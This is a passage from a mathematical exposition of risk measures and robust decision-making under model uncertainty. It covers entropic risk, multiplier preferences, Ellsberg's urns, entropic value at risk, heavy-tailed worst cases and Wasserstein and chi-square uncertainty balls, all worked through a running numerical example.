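This is a supremum rather than a maximum because log w is minus infinity at any outcome with zero probability under Q, a value bounded functions can only approach. For the Q that doubles the two largest losses, f = L/5 gives 0.7 − 0.656 = 0.044, while f = log w gives the full 0.139.

Applied to f = L/λ, the inequality provides a guarantee that holds for every Q and every λ:

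E_Q(L) ≤ ρ_λ(L) + λKL(Q,P).

Setting λ = 5 shows that no distribution with relative entropy of 0.139 or less has an expected loss above 3.28 + 0.69 = 3.97. Each value of λ gives such a bound, and the smallest is the exact worst case over a ball of that radius.

### Between the mean and the largest loss

Because λ is a price, raising it makes every distribution other than P less attractive, so entropic risk falls. To see how, expand the exponential and then the logarithm in powers of 1/λ:

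ρ_λ(L) = mean + variance/(2λ) + κ₃/(6λ²) + κ₄/(24λ³) + …

The mean, the variance, κ₃, κ₄ and so on are the cumulants of the loss. The third, κ₃, is the average cubed deviation from the mean, and it is positive when the long tail is on the side of large losses. In the running example it is 50.4. At λ = 5, the mean and variance terms give 2 + 0.92 = 2.92, and the κ₃ term adds 0.34, for a total of 3.26. The exact value is 3.28.

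The series can mislead when λ is small. At λ = 1 its first three terms are 2, 4.6 and 8.4, which add up to 15, more than the largest possible loss. The exact values are as follows:

| λ | Entropic risk | Mean + variance/(2λ) | Tilted probability of the loss of 10 | Expected loss under Q* | Relative entropy of Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.71 | 6.60 | 0.99 | 9.96 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 5.69 | 4.30 | 0.86 | 9.03 | 1.67 |
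| 5 | 3.28 | 2.92 | 0.38 | 4.89 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 2.25 | 2.23 | 0.15 | 2.53 | 0.01 |

Entropic risk approaches the mean as λ grows without limit and the largest loss, 10, as λ approaches zero. The identity gives the rate of the second limit. A distribution that puts all its probability on the largest loss has relative entropy log 10, so entropic risk is at least 10 − λ log 10. At λ = 1 this bound is 7.70, just below the true value.

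For normally distributed losses, the expansion stops at the variance because all higher cumulants are zero. If the mean is μ and the variance is σ², entropic risk is exactly μ + σ²/(2λ). The worst-case distribution is also normal with the same variance, but its mean is higher by σ²/λ. The relative entropy penalty is σ²/(2λ), which offsets half of that increase.

For other losses, the higher cumulants are needed to preserve monotonicity. The mean plus a multiple of the variance is not monotone, and neither is the mean plus a standard deviation. At λ = 1, the mean plus half the variance gives the free ticket with a one-in-ten chance of winning 10 a score of −1 + 9/2 = 3.5, which is worse than the score of 0 for having no ticket. Its entropic risk is log(0.9 + 0.1e⁻¹⁰), about −0.11, which correctly ranks the ticket as better than no ticket.

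Entropic risk can also be infinite when losses have heavy tails. If losses follow an exponential distribution with mean 2, E_P[exp(L/λ)] is infinite for every λ ≤ 2. If they follow a lognormal distribution, a common model for insurance claims, it is infinite for every λ. The estimate from a finite sample is always finite, so an analyst who looks only at that estimate may not notice that the true value is infinite.

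### Convex but not coherent

Entropic risk fails the scaling axiom because its penalty does not grow with the losses. At λ = 5, doubling every loss in the running example roughly triples entropic risk, from 3.28 to 9.92. The pooling axiom fails for the same reason, since two identical positions have a combined risk of 9.92, while their separate risks add up to 6.56.

If two losses L and M are independent, the average of exp((L + M)/λ) is the product of the averages of exp(L/λ) and exp(M/λ), so their entropic risks add. At λ = 5, an insurer with a hundred independent copies of the running example has an entropic risk of 328, a hundred times that of one copy, so pooling alone does not reduce the risk per copy. Sharing the pool equally among a hundred people with the same λ does help, lowering each person's entropic risk from 3.28 to 2.01.

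λ has the same units as the loss. Changing from pounds to pence multiplies every loss by 100, so λ must also be multiplied by 100 or the ranking of decisions may change. CVaR's tail fraction stays the same when the units change.

### The same score from exponential utility

Now suppose that somebody trusts P completely and simply dislikes large losses more than in proportion to their size. Let the displeasure from a loss L be exp(L/λ). A sure loss of m is as bad as the random loss L when

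exp(m/λ) = E_P[exp(L/λ)], which means m = λ log E_P[exp(L/λ)].

The equivalent sure loss is the entropic risk. At λ = 5, this person would accept a certain loss of up to 3.28, or 1.28 more than the mean, to avoid the random loss in the running example. Economists call 1/λ the coefficient of absolute risk aversion.

The exponential form follows from the shift rule and aversion to risk. Suppose the displeasure from a loss x is v(x), for some smooth increasing function v, and that the equivalent sure loss obeys the shift rule. Adding a constant k to every loss then cannot change any ranking, so v(x + k) must rank losses exactly as v(x) does. Under expected-utility theory, this requires v(x + k) = a(k)v(x) + b(k) for some numbers a(k) and b(k). Differentiating in x gives v′(x + k) = a(k)v′(x), so adding k to x multiplies the slope by the same factor for every x. Only exponential and linear functions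 have this property. People who are averse to risk, trust P and obey the shift rule therefore use entropic risk.

The shift rule may be too strict to describe people well, because it implies that a millionaire and a poor person with the same λ would pay the same amount to avoid the same gamble. But a fixed λ makes calculation easy and, unlike CVaR, keeps plans consistent over time.

### Two managers who always agree

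Two managers, Anna and Ben, face the same decisions and start from the same P. Anna trusts P and has exponential displeasure with λ = 5. Ben cares only about his expected loss, but he distrusts P, so he scores each decision by the maximum over Q of E_Q(L) − 5KL(Q,P). By the Donsker-Varadhan identity, Anna and Ben assign the same score to any given random loss, so they choose the same decision from every menu.

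Ben's criterion comes from macroeconomics, where Hansen and Sargent (2001) proposed it in *Robust Control and Model Uncertainty* for decision makers who have a best guess at the true model but do not fully trust it. Economists call these multiplier preferences because λ acts as a Lagrange multiplier. They usually write them in terms of a utility u, so the worst distribution Q minimises E_Q(u) + λKL(Q,P). Setting u = −L gives Ben's criterion with the sign reversed. A second paper from the same year, *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory*, applies this distrust of models to whole economies, in which both private agents and policy makers recognise that their models are approximations.

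Anna and Ben's agreement matters for whether it is rational to plan for the worst case. Anna satisfies the ordinary axioms of expected utility, and Ben makes the same choices, so he satisfies them too. Any charge of inconsistency against him would therefore apply equally to her. But Ben is no better protected than Anna, because the guarantee E_Q(L) ≤ ρ_λ(L) + λKL(Q,P) also covers her decisions, although she never worried about Q.

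Jaiswal and colleagues use the formula for the same reasons as Anna. They acknowledge the link with robust optimisation but say their method is not explicitly robust, because "we 'trust' the posterior distribution". They use the maximum over distributions only to make the calculation feasible.

### What the axioms require

The identity uses relative entropy, but economists have studied other divergences too. They usually let each decision assign a lottery with known odds to each state of the world, while the probabilities of the states are unknown. Mixing two decisions means mixing their lotteries state by state.

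Gilboa and Schmeidler derived worst-case expected utility, which economists call maxmin expected utility, by weakening the classical independence axiom. Under that axiom, someone who prefers decision f to decision g must also prefer a mixture of f with any third decision h to the same mixture of g with h. Gilboa and Schmeidler required this only when h gives the same lottery in every state. An h that varies across states may hedge g but not f, by doing well where g does badly. They also added an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which mixing two equally good decisions never produces a worse one.

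Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, weakened independence further. Their axiom lets one constant lottery replace another in a mixture but keeps the weights fixed. This gives variational preferences, which rank choices by the minimum over Q of E_Q(u) + c(Q), for a general penalty c. In their interpretation, u describes the person's attitude to risk and c describes the attitude to ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about the probabilities.

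These axioms closely match the ones for risk measures. Write L for the loss of utility:

| Preferences | Score of a decision | Properties of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin expected utility | max of E_Q(L) over a set | Monotonicity, shift rule, convexity, scaling |
| Variational | sup of E_Q(L) − c(Q) | Monotonicity, shift rule, convexity |
| Multiplier | max of E_Q(L) − λKL(Q,P) | Monotonicity, shift rule, convexity, sure-thing principle |

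The sure-thing principle in the last row, due to Leonard Savage, is that if two decisions have the same consequences in some states, the choice between them should not depend on what those consequences are. Strzalecki (2011) proved in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* that adding this principle to the axioms for variational preferences leaves exactly the multiplier preferences, provided that at least three disjoint events matter to the person. The proof combines the sure-thing principle, which produces an expected-utility form, with the shift rule, which makes that form exponential.

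CVaR can violate the principle. Suppose there are ten equally likely outcomes. Decision f loses 4 in the first and nothing in the second, while g loses 2.5 in each of those two. If both decisions lose nothing in the other eight, CVaR at α = 0.2 is 2 for f and 2.5 for g, so f is better. If both instead lose 10 in one of those eight, the worst two outcomes include that shared loss, and CVaR is 7 for f and 6.25 for g, so g is better. Entropic risk at λ = 5 is lower for f in both cases, because the shared outcomes add the same amount to each sum of exponentials.

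Relative entropy is therefore the only divergence under which Ben's choices always match those of someone who, like Anna, has a single P and a fixed utility function. Strzalecki's theorem also implies that a risk-averse person who trusts P and uses any utility function other than the exponential is not making variational choices.

### Two urns

Even with relative entropy, we can tell Anna and Ben apart if some of the odds are known for certain. Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment uses two urns to do this. One contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion, and the other contains 50 of each. Most people do not care which colour they bet on in either urn, but they would rather bet on the urn with known contents. No single probability explains this, because indifference between the colours implies a probability of one half in the unknown urn, which makes the two urns equivalent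 for anyone who maximises expected utility.

Suppose a red ball costs the holder of a bet 10 and a black ball costs nothing. Ben is neutral towards known odds, so he scores the 50–50 urn at 5. For the other urn his best guess is also one half, but he does not trust it, and his score is

5 log((1 + e²)/2) = 7.17.

He would pay up to 2.17 to swap urns. Anna applies her exponential displeasure to both urns and scores each at 7.17, so she would pay nothing to swap. We could not have seen this difference using only losses that depend on the unknown urn. Strzalecki explains that separating multiplier preferences from expected utility requires at least two sources of uncertainty.

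Strzalecki proposes measuring distrust by asking a person two questions. The person first states the sure amount they value as much as the bet on known odds, which reveals the curvature of their utility. They then do the same for the bet on the unknown urn, and with the curvature already fixed, this second answer determines λ. Strzalecki suggests comparing these values of λ with those macroeconomists infer from aggregate data, since estimates of ordinary risk aversion from the two kinds of evidence have disagreed. He also proves a version of the theorem without known odds, in which both sources of uncertainty are subjective and the person is warier of one than the other.

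### One attitude or two?

Ellsberg's choices are the most direct evidence for two attitudes, since a person with a single attitude would have no reason to pay for the swap. Some evidence about the brain also supports this distinction. Kuhn and colleagues cite a 2021 meta-analysis in which risk and ambiguity both engaged the anterior insula, while risk also activated the ventral striatum and ambiguity also activated the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. They mention that rhesus monkeys also avoid ambiguous gambles for juice. But different brain mechanisms do not settle whether people should treat risk and ambiguity differently, and the monkeys' behavior gives little support to the view that ambiguity aversion is a considered response to doubtful models.

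A stronger argument is that the right λ depends on different things for Anna and Ben. Anna's λ is a matter of taste, so more data about the ten losses give her no reason to change it. Ben's λ reflects how far P can be trusted, so it should rise as evidence for P accumulates. If a thousand new observations confirm the old frequencies, Anna should still score the running example at 3.28, but Ben's score should move towards 2.

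Hansen and Sargent (2010), in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, recommend using detection error probabilities to decide how much distrust is plausible. A statistician sees n observations and must say whether they came from P or from the worst-case distribution Q*. If the statistician would often be wrong, the data cannot rule out Q*, and guarding against it is reasonable. For normal losses, the probability of error is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds √n σ/(2λ). With the variance of the running example, 9.2, and λ = 5, it is about 17% for ten observations but only 0.1% for a hundred. Keeping the error probability at 10% would require a λ of about 12 with a hundred observations and 37 with a thousand. Choosing 10% is still a judgement, but one about evidence, and nobody would set Anna's risk aversion this way.

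The main objection is that choices cannot reveal motives. Nehring (2016) argues that a representation theorem restates a class of behaviour in convenient mathematical form without explaining it. Ben's choices between Ellsberg's urns fit someone who considers many distributions for the unknown urn, but they equally fit someone who is sure that its odds are even and dislikes variability more when it comes from that urn. Strzalecki (2013) describes these as two families of models, one with poorly specified beliefs and one with different attitudes to risk and ambiguity. Multiplier preferences belong to both. The swap price therefore shows that a person treats the two urns differently, but not that they distrust a probability.

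One can also argue that paying for the swap is a mistake. Someone who may choose the colour can toss a fair coin to decide, which makes the chance of losing one half whatever the urn contains. On Ben's own criterion, the coin lowers his score from 7.17 to 5, so he should pay nothing to change urns. This objection is convincing for urns, but it depends on an opposite bet being available. A firm that would lose money in a recession usually cannot toss a coin for the chance to gain from one instead.

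*Objective and Subjective Rationality* offers a way to keep both standards. It calls choosing f over g objectively rational if f's expected utility is at least as high as g's under every distribution in the set, and subjectively rational if f's lowest expected utility over the set is at least as high as g's. Suppose the set contains only P and the Q that doubles the probabilities of the two largest losses, and compare the running example with a sure loss of 3. The running example has an expected loss of 2 under P and 3.5 under Q, so neither choice is objectively rational. Choosing the sure loss is subjectively rational because 3 is less than the running example's worst expected loss of 3.5. On this account, the subjective standard decides cases where the distributions disagree, and it never reverses a ranking on which they all agree.

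Accepting two attitudes does not require a constant λ. *Absolute and Relative Ambiguity Attitudes* (Fabbri, Principi and Stanca, 2024) starts from experiments by Baillon and Placido in which people tolerated ambiguity better as they became better off. A constant λ cannot reproduce this, because adding the same utility to every outcome leaves the worst-case distribution and the premium unchanged. We may also need more than two attitudes. *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments* (Hansen and Miao, 2018) separates doubt about which of several models is right from the fear that all of them are wrong. Collecting data can resolve the doubt about which model is right, but if every model is wrong, more data may only identify the least bad one.

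## The relative-entropy ball and entropic value at risk

Ben applies a penalty of 5 for each unit of relative entropy between P and the distribution he fears. He could instead set a limit r, considering every distribution within relative entropy r of P without penalty and ignoring the rest. His score would then be the worst-case expectation over a relative-entropy ball. The worst case is still a tilted distribution, but decisions can rank differently under the ball than under the penalty. For some common loss distributions, the worst-case expectation over the ball is infinite.

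### Finding the price that fits the radius

Duality turns the cap r into a price λ. At a given price, the remaining problem is to maximise E_Q(L) − λKL(Q,P) over all Q, and by the Donsker-Varadhan identity the maximum is the entropic risk ρ_λ(L). Hence

max of E_Q(L) over all Q with KL(Q,P) ≤ r = min over λ > 0 of { ρ_λ(L) + λr }.

Every Q in the ball has relative entropy KL(Q,P) at most r, so the guarantee E_Q(L) ≤ ρ_λ(L) + λKL(Q,P) implies that the worst-case expectation over the ball is at most ρ_λ(L) + λr for every λ. The bound is exact at the λ whose tilted distribution has relative entropy r, because that distribution lies in the ball and satisfies the guarantee with equality.

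For the running example, four prices give these bounds (sums use unrounded values):

| λ | Entropic risk | Bound at r = 0.322 | Bound at r = log 5 = 1.609 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.71 | 8.03 | 9.31 |
| 2 | 5.69 | 6.34 | 8.91 |
| 5 | 3.28 | 4.89 | 11.33 |
| 20 | 2.25 | 8.69 | 34.44 |

The tilted distribution at λ = 5 has relative entropy 0.322, so λ = 5 is the optimal multiplier for a ball of radius 0.322. The worst-case expectation over that ball is the expected loss under the tilted distribution, 4.89.

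The minimising λ falls as the radius r grows. Once r reaches log 10 ≈ 2.30, the ball includes the distribution that puts all its probability on the loss of 10, and the minimising λ is zero. Hu and Hong prove in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* that the minimising λ is zero exactly when the largest loss is finite and has probability at least exp(−r) under P.

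Ahmadi-Javid (2012), in *Entropic Value-at-Risk*, wrote the radius as log(1/α) and gave the measure its name, usually shortened to EVaR. Like CVaR, EVaR is coherent, equals the mean at α = 1, and approaches the largest loss as α approaches zero. Knispel and Föllmer (2011), in *Entropic Risk Measures*, had already studied a coherent version of entropic risk and connected it with large deviations, the theory of how fast the probabilities of rare events shrink.

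### The same formula from a tail bound

The name "value at risk" comes from a second derivation, which never mentions an alternative distribution. For any λ > 0, exp((L − x)/λ) is at least 1 when L is at least x, and it is positive otherwise. Its average is therefore at least the probability that L reaches x:

P(L ≥ x) ≤ E_P[exp((L − x)/λ)] = exp((ρ_λ(L) − x)/λ).

This is the Chernoff bound. Setting the right-hand side equal to α and solving for x gives

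x = ρ_λ(L) + λ log(1/α).

Losses reach this level with probability at most α, so VaR cannot exceed it. Each λ gives such a level, and EVaR is the lowest of them.

Engineers use the same bound when they need a quantity, such as the load on a beam minus its strength, to stay at or below zero except with probability α. Limiting that probability directly often makes the optimisation problem non-convex, so a standard substitute, the Bernstein approximation, requires EVaR to be at most zero. Hu and Hong show that this is the same as requiring the expected value to be at most zero under every distribution in the ball of radius log(1/α). The same calculation therefore limits both the probability of failure under P and the worst-case expectation when P is in doubt.

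The correspondence expresses the radius as a familiar tail fraction α, but it does not measure how wrong P might be. A radius of 0.5 corresponds to α = 0.61, and α = 0.05 corresponds to a radius of about 3, which is a very large allowance for estimation error. With normal losses, the worst-case distribution at that radius has a mean 2.45 standard deviations higher than P's, and two observations are enough to tell the two distributions apart with an error rate of about 4%. A tail fraction chosen by habit therefore protects against distributions that even a small data set would rule out.

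### VaR, CVaR and EVaR in order

At the same α, EVaR is never below CVaR. CVaR's uncertainty set contains the distributions whose likelihood ratio w is at most 1/α. For any of them,

KL(Q,P) = E_Q(log w) ≤ log(1/α),

so it also belongs to EVaR's ball. A maximum over a larger set cannot be smaller. Delbaen (2015), in *Remark on the Paper "Entropic Value-at-Risk"*, obtains the ordering from the same inclusion, with gains in place of losses. CVaR is at least VaR because it averages losses at or above VaR, so VaR ≤ CVaR ≤ EVaR ≤ largest loss. In the running example:

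| α | Radius of the ball | VaR | CVaR | EVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.725 | 0.322 | 0 | 2.76 | 4.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 1 | 3.80 | 6.42 |
| 0.2 | 1.609 | 2 | 7.50 | 8.91 |
| 0.1 | 2.303 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

At α = 0.2, CVaR's worst-case distribution has relative entropy log 5, so it lies on the edge of the ball. The ball also contains distributions that multiply some probabilities under P by more than 5, which is CVaR's cap. EVaR's worst-case distribution gives the loss of 10 a probability of 0.85, which is 8.5 times its probability under P.

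The difference is much larger for rare events. Delbaen finds the lowest probability that any distribution in the ball can give to an event, and reversing the signs gives the highest. The cheapest way to raise an event's probability is to multiply every outcome inside it by one factor and every outcome outside it by another. That leaves a single unknown, q, the event's new probability. If the event has probability p under P, then q can rise until

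q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = log(1/α).

At α = 0.2, CVaR's cap allows the probability of an event to rise from 0.001 to at most 0.005. The relative-entropy ball allows it to rise to 0.32, and allows a probability of one in a million to rise to 0.15. The ball therefore avoids the objection that the cap excludes modest errors in small probabilities, but it also allows very large ones.

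By the same equation, keeping the probability of failure at or below 5% under every distribution within a radius of only 0.1 requires a probability of at most about 0.27% under P. Hu and Hong prove that such a robust limit always reduces to a stricter limit under P, so it is no harder to compute than the original.

EVaR also depends on losses that don't affect CVaR. In the running example, raising the loss of 2 to 3 leaves CVaR at α = 0.2 unchanged but raises EVaR by about 0.02, because the tilted distribution gives every outcome some probability. Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti (2019), in *Portfolio optimization with entropic value-at-risk*, prove more generally that EVaR is strictly monotone for a broad class of losses, including all those with continuous distributions. Strict monotonicity fails in the running example at α = 0.1, where EVaR depends only on the loss of 10.

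Ahmadi-Javid argued for EVaR over CVaR largely on computational grounds. A hundred independent losses with ten outcomes each have 10¹⁰⁰ joint outcomes, and the CVaR of their sum depends on how those outcomes combine. EVaR uses the average of exp(sum/λ), which is the product of a hundred separate averages, so each value of λ requires only a thousand exponentials. Simulation can still estimate CVaR here, so EVaR's advantage is in exact calculation.

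### When the radius is small

For a small radius the best λ is large, and entropic risk is then close to the mean plus variance/(2λ). Minimising variance/(2λ) + λr over λ gives

worst-case expectation ≈ mean + √(2r · variance).

For normal losses, the formula is exact at every radius, and at α = 0.05 EVaR is 2.45 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.06 for CVaR and 1.64 for VaR.

In the running example at r = 0.322, the formula gives 4.43, and the true value is 4.89. Most of the gap comes from skewness. The next term, κ₃r/(3 · variance), adds 0.59 and brings the result to 5.02, which is slightly too high. At r = 0.0137, the radius that corresponds to λ = 20, the simple formula gives 2.50, and the true value is 2.53. Above about r = 3.48, the simple formula gives values greater than 10, the largest possible loss.

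### Ball against penalty

The ball and the penalty respond differently when losses are scaled, though people often treat them as interchangeable because both lead to tilted distributions. If every loss in the running example doubles, the ball of radius 0.322 keeps the same worst-case distribution, its λ doubles to 10, and the score doubles to 9.77. With a fixed penalty of λ = 5, the worst-case distribution moves further from P and its relative entropy rises from 0.32 to 1.27, so entropic risk roughly triples.

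A solution of the ball problem always solves some penalty problem. Let L(x) be the loss from decision x, and suppose that x* and a positive multiplier λ* together minimise ρ_λ(L(x)) + λr. With λ fixed at λ*, the term λr is the same for every decision, so x* also minimises entropic risk at λ*. Melo uses this link to compare robust models of costly attention built on a ball with those built on a penalty.

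The converse requires the losses to be convex in x and the permitted decisions to form a convex set. Suppose x̂ minimises entropic risk at a fixed λ, and let Q̂ be its tilted distribution, with relative entropy r̂. Under these conditions, x̂ also minimises the expected loss under Q̂. Since Q̂ lies in the ball of radius r̂, any other decision's worst case over the ball is at least its expected loss under Q̂, which is at least x̂'s expected loss under Q̂. The latter equals x̂'s worst case over the ball, so x̂ solves the ball problem at r̂.

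The converse can fail when the menu is finite. If Ben must choose between the running example and a sure loss of 4, then with a penalty of λ = 5 he takes the running example, which scores 3.28. The worst-case distribution behind that score has relative entropy 0.322. If he uses a ball of that radius instead of the penalty, the running example scores 4.89, so he takes the sure loss.

He could also mix the two, bearing a share x of the running example and a share 1 − x of the sure loss. The decisions then form a convex set, so the converse applies. At λ = 5 the best share is about 0.75, and the corresponding radius is 0.166. At that radius the running example's worst-case expectation is exactly 4, so every share has a worst-case expectation of 4 and 0.75 is no better than any other. A share of 1 is best at a smaller radius, and a share of 0 at a larger one, because the scaling rule makes the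 worst-case expectation linear in x.

No radius makes the two methods agree on every menu. At λ = 5, Ben prefers the running example to a sure loss of 3.5, but he prefers a sure loss of 7 to twice the running example. Doubling both options never changes the choice under a ball of any radius.

Pooling separates them too. Under a penalty, a hundred independent copies of the running example score a hundred times as much as one. Under the ball, their score is

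min over λ of { 100ρ_λ(L) + λr } = 100 × min over λ of { ρ_λ(L) + λr/100 }.

Each copy therefore has the same score as a single loss at one hundredth of the radius. At r = 0.322 the score is 2.25 per copy, or 225 in total. The per-copy margin over the mean shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of copies. Föllmer and Knispel's *Convex Capital Requirements for Large Portfolios* (2011) studies this decay for insurance premiums and for convex risk measures more generally.

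An insurer should be careful with this reduction, because diversification reduces the effect of chance but not of an error the model makes about every loss. The radius applies to the joint distribution of all hundred losses. If P is wrong about each loss in the same way, the relative entropies add, so a joint radius of 0.322 allows only 0.0032 for each. Guarding against an error of 0.322 in every loss requires a joint radius of 32.2, which brings the score back to 4.89 per loss.

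When distrust comes from limited data, a ball seems the better choice, because the evidence against a distribution does not depend on the size of the bet. A penalty is more natural when larger stakes should make the decision maker more cautious. A ball also gives some protection against distributions outside it. At the optimal λ*, the expected loss under such a distribution is at most the worst-case expectation over the ball plus λ* times the amount by which its relative entropy exceeds r. In the running example with r = 0.322, a distribution with relative entropy 0.422 has an expected loss of at most 5.39.

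### Heavy tails and infinite worst cases

The ball allows large relative increases in the probability of rare events, which becomes a serious problem when those events have very large losses. Suppose losses reach a level x with probability p under P, and we move a share q of all probability onto that tail, leaving the proportions within the tail unchanged. Because relative entropy is convex, the new distribution's relative entropy with respect to P is at most q log(1/p), so a ball of radius r permits q = r/log(1/p). As p shrinks, this share falls only in inverse proportion to log(1/p), while the loss x may grow much faster than log(1/p).

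Take losses that exceed x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1. Their mean is 1.5 and their variance is 0.75, so nothing looks alarming. With a radius of only 0.01, the ball permits these shifts:

| Loss level x | Probability of exceeding x under P | Share moved to the tail | Increase in expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁻³ | 0.0014 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.0005 | 0.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.0002 | 362 |
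| 1,000,000,000 | 10⁻²⁷ | 0.0002 | 241,000 |

The increases have no upper limit, so the worst-case expectation is infinite for every positive radius. Hu and Hong prove that the worst case is finite exactly when exp(L/λ) has a finite mean for some λ. Exponential losses with mean 2 meet this condition. Their entropic risk is infinite for λ ≤ 2, but the minimisation includes larger values of λ, and their EVaR at α = 0.2 is about 7.99. Lognormal losses do not meet the condition, and neither do losses with power-law tails like those in the table.

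The problem is hard to see in a sample because the sample's worst-case expectation never exceeds its largest observation. A thousand draws from the distribution in the table would typically give an estimate of about 1.6 at r = 0.01. An analyst would need around a billion draws to expect one loss above 1,000. The estimate grows without limit as data accumulate, but too slowly for anyone to notice.

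Hu and Hong show that the problem extends to any distance that stays small whenever relative entropy is small, including total variation and the Hellinger distance. Balls for those distances contain relative-entropy balls, so their worst case is also infinite. They suggest adding direct limits on the likelihood ratio. If no outcome may become more than 100 times as likely, for example, the worst-case expectation cannot exceed CVaR at α = 0.01, which is finite whenever the mean is.

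*EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (Deo, 2025) studies the related problem of the worst-case CVaR over an uncertainty set as the tail fraction α shrinks to zero. For common sets, this can grow much faster than CVaR under P. A Wasserstein ball of radius ε allows the worst losses, with total probability α, to increase by ε/α, which adds ε/α to CVaR. For exponential losses with mean 2, CVaR at α = 10⁻⁶ is about 30, and a Wasserstein radius of 0.01 adds 10,000. The paper also proves that divergences with polynomial growth, such as chi-square, inflate CVaR by at least a constant factor when tails are light and by at least a power when they are heavy.

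Deo's remedy changes both the divergence and the centre of the ball. The function φ must grow faster than any polynomial, which excludes distributions with heavier tails than the centre. One such function is φ(t) = exp(t − 1) − t. With this φ and a radius of log 5, an event with probability one in a million can become only about fifteen times as likely, compared with nearly 150,000 times under relative entropy. The radii of the two balls are not directly comparable, but no reasonable rescaling would close that gap. For the centre, Deo uses extreme value theory, the statistics of very large observations, to estimate the tail at a level where data are still plentiful and extrapolate to the rarer level of interest.

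With light tails, the ratio of the resulting worst-case CVaR to the true CVaR tends to 1 as α shrinks. With heavy tails, Deo proves only that the ratio of their logarithms tends to 1, which would hold even if the worst-case CVaR were ten times the true CVaR at every α. In experiments with synthetic data, Danish fire losses and equity returns, the method was much less conservative than the standard balls and did not understate risk. However, it assumes that the tail continues in a regular way beyond the data, which the same data can hardly test.

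### Outcomes that P rules out

When losses have heavy tails, the ball allows too much reweighting of outcomes, but it can never give positive probability to an outcome that has probability zero under P. EVaR, like CVaR, therefore never exceeds the largest loss with positive probability under P. Giving an omitted disaster positive probability under P fixes this, but the result then depends heavily on which disasters are included. At α = 0.2, the ball can raise a disaster's probability from one in a million to about 0.15, while an omitted disaster stays at zero.

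Ganguly and Křetínský (2026), in *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, replace the relative-entropy ball with a Wasserstein ball. Their motivating case is a drone crossing a canyon, whose model of the wind may come to assign no probability to a fatal gust. If d(s,s′) is the distance between outcomes s and s′, the distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance over which probability must move to turn one into the other. The worst-case expectation over a ball of radius ε is

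min over λ ≥ 0 of { λε + E_P[ max over s′ of (L(s′) − λd(s,s′)) ] }.

As in the formula for EVaR, λ is a penalty rate, but here it applies to the distance an outcome is moved. The maximum inside the formula is taken over all the points to which an outcome could be moved, and it is reached where the loss minus the penalty is greatest.

Suppose the running example has an eleventh outcome, with a loss of 100 and probability zero under P. The original ten outcomes are at distance 1 from one another and at distance 2 from the new one. With ε = 0.02, the Wasserstein ball allows 0.01 of probability to move from the zero losses to the new outcome, which raises the worst-case expectation from 2 to 3. If the new outcome's loss is 1,000 instead, the worst-case expectation rises to 12. EVaR is the same in both cases for every α.

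Ganguly and Křetínský tested this numerically by raising the loss in a zero-probability disaster from 50 to 1,000. EVaR did not change, but the Wasserstein measure rose by 807.5. The Wasserstein measure rises with the disaster's loss at a rate equal to the disaster's worst-case probability, so that probability must have averaged 0.85 over the range, which shows how pessimistic the chosen radius was. The test confirms that the Wasserstein measure detects such disasters, but not that the size of its response is sensible.

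EVaR at α is also at most the Wasserstein risk measure with radius D√(½ log(1/α)), where D is the greatest distance between any two outcomes. This bound is of little use for the usual tail fractions, because once α falls below about 0.135, the radius exceeds D, the ball contains every distribution, and the bound equals the largest possible loss.

The worst-case expectation over a Wasserstein ball depends heavily on the choice of distance. If the distance between two outcomes is the difference between their losses, a ball of radius ε raises the expected loss by at most ε, however large the possible disaster. The distance must therefore reflect how easily one situation could turn into another, which is a matter of judgment. Ganguly and Křetínský set the radius in proportion to the uncertainty in the drone's current belief about the wind, so the drone becomes less cautious as it gathers evidence.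 But the radius also shrinks to zero if the drone becomes certain of a false belief.

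## Chi-square, total variation and the general rule

A relative-entropy ball contains distributions that make rare events thousands of times as likely, so the worst case is infinite for many heavy-tailed losses. A chi-square ball is stricter because it squares the deviations of the likelihood ratio. For small radii, its worst-case expectation is the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. This result and the earlier ones are special cases of a formula that covers any φ-divergence.

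### The chi-square ball

With φ(s) = (s − 1)², the divergence of Q from P is the average of (w − 1)² under P, which is the variance of the likelihood ratio w. Many papers use half this φ, so a radius of 0.5 in those papers corresponds to a radius of 1 here.

Because w averages 1, subtracting the mean loss inside the expectation changes nothing, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

E_Q(L) − mean = E_P[(w − 1)(L − mean)] ≤ √(E_P[(w − 1)²] · variance) ≤ √(r · variance).

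Both inequalities become equalities when w = 1 + √(r/variance) · (L − mean). If no outcome gets a negative weight, this w defines a distribution in the ball, and the worst-case expectation is exactly mean + √(r · variance). Kuhn and colleagues prove a converse, that the chi-square divergence of Q is the largest possible ratio of the squared change in the mean of a bounded function of the outcome to that function's variance under P.

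In the running example, the zeros are 2 below the mean, so their weight reaches zero when √(r/9.2) = 0.5, which means r = 2.3. The table gives the worst-case likelihood ratios up to that radius and beyond it:

| Loss | Number of outcomes | r = 1 | r = 2.3 | r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.34 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.99 | 2.5 | 2.86 |
| 10 | 1 | 3.64 | 5 | 6.43 |
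| Worst-case expectation | | 5.03 | 6.6 | 8 |

At r = 4 the simple formula would give each zero a likelihood ratio of −0.32 and a worst-case expectation of 8.07. To get the correct value, we can adapt the proof for CVaR. For any number t,

E_Q(L) ≤ t + E_P[w(L − t)+] ≤ t + √(1 + r) · √(E_P[((L − t)+)²]),

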